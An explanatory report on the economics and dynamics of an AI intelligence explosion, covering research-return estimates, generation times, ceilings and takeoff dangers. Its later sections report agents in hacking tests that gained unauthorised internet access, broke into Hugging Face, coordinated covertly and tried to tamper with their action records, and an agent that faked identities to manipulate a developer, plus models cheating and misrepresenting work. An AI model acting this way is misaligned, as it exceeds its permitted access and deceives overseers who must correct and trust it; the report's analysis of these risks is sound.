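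2. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute has not sped up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary gain may be about 10 times.

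A tenfold gain in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic employees now informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports were unreliable in March, and there is no obvious reason they would be more reliable now.

Others disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or about a 40-fold gain if the staff survey was right. If Anthropic's conversion is correct, a 12-fold gain cannot have doubled progress, so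 something other than AI must explain much of the acceleration. If Cotra's is correct, experimental compute has so far limited research less than the more pessimistic estimates in the previous section imply.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress while the number of people and chips stays the same. Whether that happens depends on three quantities:

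1. **The return to research.** This is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so they put r at 1.
2. **The gain in capability from better software.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
3. **The gain in research from better AI.** This is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

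If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency at least doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%. The exact expression is 1/6.5, because the ECI rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

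Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as they reported in March, each of those points added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of 15%.

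The true figure could be lower still. Staff probably overestimated their gain, and they reported only the increase in their own output, though labour is just one part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute count equally towards that effort, quadrupling labour only doubles the total, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 12-fold gain that staff now report does not settle the matter, because it involves newer models. For example, if those models score 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 12-fold gain is about 13% per point.

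The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Ho estimated that efficiency across all training rose tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to these values and keeps growth in research effort at threefold.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
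|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 4% |

A gain of 9% per point is too small for AI progress to sustain itself if software improves threefold a year, but large enough if it improves tenfold. The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of past software progress is right, as well as on the staff survey.

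### An estimate from past trends

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI uses historical trends instead of staff reports. He argues that an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to need less compute for the tasks it already does. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the ceiling described in the previous section, and taking over more tasks without those gains spreads the same chips over more work.

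Each condition has its own return to research, which must exceed 1. For cost, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power AI needs to reach a fixed result is falling. One, based on the price of running open models that answer graduate-level science questions, implies a 3.2-fold gain a year. Two others, from training language models and image-recognition systems, imply yearly gains of roughly 2.5 to 2.7 times. The last leaves out improvements that help only at large scale, and implies a gain of only about 9% a year. The weighted result is about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, and dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives a return of 1.07.

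Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share in four steps:

1. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 this has doubled about every 131 days.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software. Only this part counts, because the stock of chips would stay the same during a software explosion.
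3. The lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people show how quickly long tasks become rarer. If AI research has the same pattern, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
4. The research tasks complement one another, so reducing the human share raises the ceiling on research more than proportionately.

Together these steps imply that doubling cumulative research effort cuts the share of work that needs people by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. That is a return of 3.45, since 2 to the power of 3.45 is about 11.

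Both returns are estimated to exceed 1, but their 95% intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 for cost and 0.60 to 8.22 for taking over tasks, include values below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. In another 37%, there was no explosion only because costs didn't fall fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published estimates and the model leaves out experimental compute.

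The inference about tasks depends heavily on the third step. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, while real research may include more long tasks, or short ones that depend on knowing what a team has already tried. Anthropic has more suitable data. In 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. They published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the results.

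The model also treats any improvement in the quality of AI's work on a task as a reduction in cost. If an AI chose research directions better than any person could, the model would treat it only as a cheaper worker. The model therefore cannot represent an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to *AI 2027*.

### Why the two estimates differ

Both calculations multiply the return to research by the number of times research effort would double when software efficiency doubles. Progress accelerates if the result exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give about 0.6, and Tadepalli's give 1.07.

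The return to research is close to 1 in both estimates, which differ mainly because they describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to research now, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli estimates what would happen in the long run if past trends continued and AI had taken over nearly all the tasks. Both could be right, in which case today's progress would depend on continued growth in staff and chips but would become self-sustaining once AI had taken over enough of the work.

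Today's models could then be well below the threshold, and we could learn little from them about how near it is. Tadepalli's calculation does not give a date, because it concerns growth rates, not the share of tasks AI can do now. Accounting for the compute that experiments need could lower both results, since Tadepalli leaves it out and Cunningham and colleagues' 9% comes from a survey about people's own output.

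AI companies could narrow the range by publishing figures they already have or could easily collect. The most valuable would show how fast the cost of running a leading model at a fixed level of performance is falling. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the variation in whether Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion, while all other inputs together account for 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations where the cost falls fastest, and in none of the fifth where it falls slowest. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of software progress.

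The share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI for research would provide an independent check on the staff survey, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. In their model, the gain in research per ECI point equals this share multiplied by the extent to which better AI can replace more AI, which older studies estimate at between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. If the true share is far below half, either progress is not close to sustaining itself or the older studies are out of date.

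There is still no direct measure of how much AI contributes to its own development. Companies could record the share of technical advances that came from AI, or give a new model to a random half of their researchers and compare the two groups' progress. The experiment would avoid relying on self-reports, and repeating it with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising.

### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

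AI progress might speed up on the tasks that improve AI without speeding up on everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities useful for improving algorithms "narrow" capabilities, and those useful in the wider economy "broad" capabilities. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. An AI could become very good at making training more efficient while improving only slowly at running a business or treating patients.

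Growth in AI's broad ability can slow even while AI research accelerates. Suppose that successive doublings of software efficiency take 12, 9 and 7 months, and that they add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to a measure of broad ability. Broad ability then rises by about 0.8 points a month during the first doubling, 0.6 during the second and 0.4 during the third. Its growth slows because each doubling of efficiency adds less to it.

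This could happen because companies can check some results quickly. A program meant to train a model faster either passes its tests or doesn't, so AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successes. A medical or business decision may take years to evaluate, and there may be little data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect a narrow acceleration to include software, games and much of mathematics, and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one.

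The evidence so far is consistent with this. Anthropic's largest measured gains are on tasks with fixed goals, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey is only weak evidence, though, because slow adoption could explain the result even if broad capabilities were accelerating.

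Superintelligence requires superiority in nearly all cognitive work, so a narrow acceleration would not be enough to complete a takeoff, but it might still lead to one. If AI that excelled at optimising algorithms found ways for AI systems to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after training, the resulting systems could improve quickly where data is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think such spillovers are possible. Whether they occur depends partly on how much of that research AI can check easily. A new learning method is harder to evaluate than a faster program, though much easier than a medical treatment.

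A narrow acceleration would also make forecasts based on benchmarks misleading, since most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks. The ECI could rise quickly while abilities it doesn't measure changed little. To detect this, researchers would have to track work that companies find hard to score, such as long projects in unfamiliar fields, and check whether AI improves at it as quickly as it does at coding.

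### Forecasts of automated AI research

People at AI companies expect AI to automate research soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. By comparison, METR's simple model projects that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

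METR's assessment led some people to expect an earlier date. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

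Both extrapolations assume that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. But the pace of progress could also double if AI gave researchers a large boost that then levelled off, or if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself, so one doubling is not enough to tell which is happening. If the feedback is self-sustaining, Anthropic's pace should keep rising well above twice the old rate, even without faster growth in its staff and computing power.

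Earlier forecasters mostly expected slower progress. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 8%. The ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so when it rises twice as fast, effective compute is growing about twice as fast. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic was much of the way to a threefold acceleration by October 2026, although the forecasts were not about a single company.

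In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the release of Mythos Preview, the writer Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because Mythos Preview was a single data point and its gains might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

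If METR's estimate is correct, it is a reason to think the superforecasters' 8% forecast was too low. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because it covers only well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

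## How long each round of improvement takes, and where improvement stops

The growth models in the earlier sections assume continuous improvement, so any gain in software immediately speeds up further research. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and often train that system before the system can help with further research. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time, and argues that it determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

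### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in the series 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. It grows faster than exponentially if the factor keeps rising. If the number of zeros doubles every year, for example, the series runs 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000. These numbers soon become enormous, but they are finite at every date.

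Singular growth, by contrast, passes every finite level before a fixed date. For example, a quantity might be 1 a year before the date, 2 six months before, 12 one month before and 365 one day before. It goes to infinity as the date approaches, so it has no value on the date itself.

Ord shows that the form of the growth equation economists use makes any accelerating progress reach infinity in a finite time. Few if any researchers expect AI to become infinitely capable, so researchers treat the infinity as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier point. The model could also be wrong about the months before the predicted infinity.

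### Why rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

Suppose a system starts at level 1, and each yearly round raises its level by the square of the current level. Over five rounds, the level rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. However fast the gains increase, the level cannot reach infinity by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

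Suppose the rounds are shorter and the gain from each is reduced in proportion, so that a half-year round adds half as much. After one year, the level is 2 with one round, 2.6 with two and 6.9 with twelve. With no waiting between improvements, it is infinite. Compound interest works similarly, in that a bank that adds interest more often pays slightly more, but the difference here is far larger.

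Ord's theorem states when improvement in rounds is singular. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many rounds.
2. The gains from the rounds add up without bound.

Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on meet the first condition, because their total never exceeds 24 months. But rounds can shrink towards zero and still add up to an unlimited total. This happens if they take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round). The third and fourth rounds together take more than six months, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.

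The gains can even shrink from round to round, as long as their sum has no limit. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

However, the theorem does not show which process is faster over a realistic period, and a takeoff could be extremely fast without being singular. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n as long as the first, and each round multiplies the level by 2 to the power of the current level. If the first round takes a month, the level goes from 1 to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two months, but it never reaches infinity. In another example, rounds shrink very slightly faster, but the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That process reaches infinity after a little over eight years, but after five years its level is only about 92.

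### Solomonoff's example and the effect of a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen if AI joined the research that makes computers cheaper. He assumed computing costs halved every four years, and that each halving would take two years once AI researchers had doubled the scientific workforce. Cheaper computers would also let a fixed budget buy more AI researchers. Depending on the budget, his equations reached an "infinity point" after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years. Solomonoff said such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He expected research capacity to grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

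Ord gives a simpler version in which AI does all the research. Each time computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. After each doubling, the time left before the four-year mark equals the length of the doubling just completed. The total time therefore approaches four years but never passes it, and computing speed goes to infinity at that point.

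Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unaffected, since the fifth takes a month and a half. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one.

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Time with no floor | Time with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.3 months | 47.5 months |
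| 10 | About 1,000 times | Just under 48 months | 51.5 months |
| 20 | About 1 million times | Just under 48 months | 61.5 months |
| 30 | About 1 billion times | Just under 48 months | 71.5 months |

With the floor, growth no longer becomes infinite but settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. The floor delays a thousandfold gain by only three and a half months but a billionfold gain by nearly two years, so it would matter much more if superintelligence were many doublings beyond AGI.

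### How long real rounds take

Ord estimates that real generation times range from seconds to decades. Changing an agent's scaffold (the tools and instructions around its model) can take seconds. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a new way of making chips takes decades.

Some experiments are already very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system called autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent typically trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change only if the result improves. Fortune (2026) reports that in two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. But five minutes was the length of one experiment on another model, and a full round of improvement would also have to produce a better agent.

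Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, retrains a working product in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to its coding model, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the number of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%. These gains are modest, and the process depends on people. Users now usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects to wait longer for feedback as its agents take on longer tasks, so more capable AI could make this kind of round longer.

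Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent might gain something by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, but probably not much unless the underlying model also improved.

Training a leading model took about three months in 2025, and Epoch AI found training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch expects this trend to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A longer run uses more computing power, but its algorithms and chips are older by the time it finishes. Epoch's estimate assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they improved ten times as fast, the same trade-off would favour runs of about one month, so companies would have a reason to shorten training.

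Changes to chip manufacturing can take much longer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, produced its first images in Japan in the mid-1980s (Hofman, *Making EUV*, 2022) but did not reach high-volume manufacturing until 2019 (ASML, *A 20-year dream becomes reality*). AI might have done much of the design work faster, but engineers would still have had to build and test the machines.

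Davidson and colleagues expect companies to use the quickest sources of improvement first. The resulting AI could then help shorten the slower loops, so they do not expect the slowest one to set the pace. As a theoretical limit, they consider effective compute doubling every day, about 100 times faster than the recent pace. They point out that companies can test some improvements to a trained model within a day, and that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, so this is weak evidence about how quickly factories could produce chips. Even a one-day minimum for each round would rule out singular growth.

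### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that having to train new models from scratch would delay a software intelligence explosion but would not stop the acceleration. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, so it can use some of its gains to shorten training.

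Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Retraining raises this to about six, because an AI company uses one doubling to halve its training time. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. The effect is greater in extreme scenarios. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company now needs two.

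The delay could also be much longer if AI suddenly took over all AI research while training runs were still long. Forethought simulates this case, with half the chips used to search for better algorithms and half used to retrain the AI continually. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial training run of 30 days | Initial training run of 100 days |
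|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5, with a faster start | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three times longer in most of these cases. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins, but much more plausible if training takes a month or less by then. Improvements that need no retraining could shorten the explosion. Retraining could delay it much more if companies could not shorten training by spreading it across enough chips.

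Progress could reach infinity only if training time shrank towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. But even a fairly long minimum training time might not matter for some time. If training time halves with every six doublings of software efficiency, a 100-day run shrinks to a week only after software has become roughly eight million times more efficient. A one-week minimum would therefore not affect a takeoff that needed a smaller gain.

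In Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought, accounting for retraining changed the chances of fitting three or ten years of progress into one year by at most two percentage points. The effect is small partly because their model also allows training to take longer when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

### What could stop improvement

Short rounds cannot keep improving AI if there is nothing left to improve. Ord describes several possible ceilings:

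- **Physics.** Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems. It would also have limited energy and materials.
- **Chips.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be less intelligent than some other program running on the same computers.
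- **Data.** Some skills depend on local knowledge or on things people cannot put into words, so an otherwise very intelligent system might have no way to learn them.

Progress could also stop before reaching any of these ceilings. The AI that begins the process might have a weakness that its successors cannot overcome, or the systems might become too complex to improve.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much effective compute could grow before it reached physical limits. Better software might add about 12 orders of magnitude, though this figure is very uncertain. Better chips might add two with current technology, or six if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that conventional computers need to erase information. Making more chips might add five using energy captured on Earth, and another nine using the Sun's entire output. Recently, an increase of three orders of magnitude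 has brought an advance comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, better software alone could allow about four such advances after AGI.

A ceiling can slow progress long before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, the returns to research drop below 1 after software has become about 70 times more efficient, and each further doubling then takes longer than the last. They warn that returns might worsen much sooner or stay high until software is close to its limit.

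Some measurements go to infinity when an ability reaches its ceiling. Suppose a program fails one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally none. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity, though the program has only become perfect at those tasks. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could behave similarly, since a model that never failed would have an infinite time horizon. Such a model might still be unable to learn new skills or do other kinds of work.

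### From acceleration to a plateau

If there is both a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could have four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds. Growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies capability by about the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before.
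4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

The third phase depends on the size of the gains from each round. If each round added a fixed amount to capability instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor, growth would be linear. Ord finds a fixed factor quite plausible, but he has no measurements of how gains would change during an explosion.

The plateau might also be temporary. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Better chips and new factories later restart the acceleration, gradually at first. In another scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI speeds up chip research and production before progress has visibly slowed.

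A plateau does not by itself make an intelligence explosion safe. Its height and the time before AI reaches it matter more. AI could level off when it is only moderately better than people, or far above human abilities. A plateau also does not limit how fast AI gets there. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Solomonoff compared a hundredfold larger scientific community to giving humanity a century of inventions in a single year, including aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers.

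### What a few months of acceleration can show

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Growth could follow several different paths from there. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability will be about 310 times its starting level at the end of the first year. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite. If growth instead stays at 30% a month because the rounds have reached their minimum length, capability will be about 18 times its starting level by then. Growth could also slow after the third month as AI approaches a ceiling, or continue to accelerate towards a singularity.

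More precise data over the same period would not establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens in all later rounds. Ord shows that no finite set of observations can settle the question without strong assumptions about how the process continues. Measurements of AI capability are also rough, and the models are very sensitive to small differences near the threshold.

Real cases of acceleration are just as ambiguous. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but later found that they had been doubling much faster since 2024. Like the doubled pace at Anthropic, this could be the start of continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster exponential.

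Ord therefore recommends measuring generation time directly, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, with separate figures for initial training and for the later reinforcement learning that uses automatically checkable answers. Rounds that kept getting shorter would be evidence of continuing acceleration. If they stopped shortening while capabilities still improved rapidly, the process might have reached Ord's third phase, in which progress is extremely fast but no longer heading towards infinity.

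## When a fast rise in capability becomes dangerous

Arguments that faster AI progress is dangerous usually combine three claims: that AI capability rises fast, that the resulting system has aims its makers did not intend, and that it can turn its capability into power over the world. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and faster progress is not dangerous in itself.

A fast rise requires feedback strong enough to overcome the shortages and delays described in earlier sections. We can't infer from a fast rise what the AI would try to do.

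Two things have to go wrong for an AI system to be left with unintended aims. Training has to give it goals its makers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment, and the makers have to miss the problem or fail to correct it. This could happen whether capability rises quickly or slowly.

To have power, a system must be able to change things outside the computers it runs on. It would need access to networks, money, machines or people willing to follow its instructions, and it would have to keep that access when others tried to take it away.

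Different dangers depend on different combinations of these claims:

| Danger | Does it need a fast rise? | Does it need unintended aims? | Does it need capability to become power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control away from people | No, but speed leaves less time to notice and respond | Yes | Yes |
| A small group uses AI to seize control | Usually, because the group needs a large lead | No, since an obedient AI would serve it better | Yes |
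| Criminals or terrorists use AI in an attack | No, but speed leaves defenders less time to prepare | No | Only in one area, such as hacking |
| Institutions cannot keep up with new technology | Yes | No | Yes, through ordinary use |

### How speed adds danger

A fast rise in capability is more dangerous if human decision-making doesn't speed up with it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. In that scenario, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have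 chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Human decisions would not speed up much with technology. If people also thought, argued and voted ten times faster, history would simply take less time. To illustrate the mismatch, Forethought suggests a second comparison, in which technology changes as it did over the last century but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

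Forethought expects this kind of acceleration because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. If the two were equal at the start of a year and both trends continued, their combined total would be about 13 times larger by the end. Technology would not speed up as much, because some steps, such as drug trials, take just as long with more researchers. Forethought accepts that progress would be uneven, but still expects a century's worth in less than a decade.

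Uneven progress is dangerous if AI speeds up threats more than the defences against them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

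Chan and colleagues think defence could keep up better in computer security, where both sides use software. But in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the difficulty has shifted from finding such flaws to repairing them fast enough.

Safety research could fall behind in the same way. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. One likely reason is that developers can tell within minutes whether a training program runs faster, but need much longer to find out how a system would behave in unfamiliar situations.

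People would also get less warning. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. If a company released a model every three months, each release would then be ahead of the last by two and a half years of progress at today's pace, instead of three months. Ord points out that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A weaker version would still come first, as Christiano argues, but it might exist for only a few weeks, and only inside the company.

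Another danger is specific to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build the next. Ord notes that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Anthropic thinks that, even without such a plan, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent but less well understood until people lose control.

Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a lasting flaw that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such flaw is 18% after ten generations and 45% after thirty. Slower progress would help only if people used the extra time to check each generation more carefully. Direct supervision is declining, however. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in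 March. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise they need to spot problems.

Finally, faster progress makes a lead more valuable. At ten times today's pace, a company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. For the same reason, it would be less reassuring that freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones.

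A large lead would also help people who wanted to seize power, even if their AI had no aims of its own. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI did more of the state's work, fewer people would be able to refuse. A group with secret access to the best system might also use it to persuade key decision-makers. Making AI reliably obedient would not prevent a seizure of power, and might make it easier.

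### Evidence that AI systems ignore their makers' intentions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on hacking tests in isolation from one another. But the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

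These agents broke several kinds of limit in one episode and interfered with the records people would use to supervise them. But OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, and the break-in may have been a way to complete those tasks. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can ignore the limits on a task, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes another case, made public in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During an unusually permissive hacking test, an Anthropic agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted.

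Both incidents happened during tests, but developers can train and test a model only in situations they can create. During a takeoff, a much more capable system would face new ones, such as a real opportunity to copy itself to outside computers or to influence its successor's training without anyone noticing. Good behaviour in earlier tests would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Such behaviour makes up most of the known misconduct, and none of it amounts to a plan to take power. But a company that automates its research will rely on AI systems to report results honestly, including results about whether the next system is safe.

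### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may continue to improve rapidly but doubt that this would quickly give it power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it will change society over decades and can remain under human control.

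Their argument begins with the steps between a new capability and its effects. A company develops the capability and builds it into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. The last step is the slowest. When factories adopted electricity, their owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories arranged around the assembly line, which used electric power much better.

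Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, applies this to software engineering, one of the first fields to adopt AI agents. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

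Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Society therefore has many opportunities to intervene, even if AI begins to improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think intelligence yields less power than people suppose. Many limits lie outside the AI system. New medical treatments often require trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. They believe people are already close to the limits of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple computer tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

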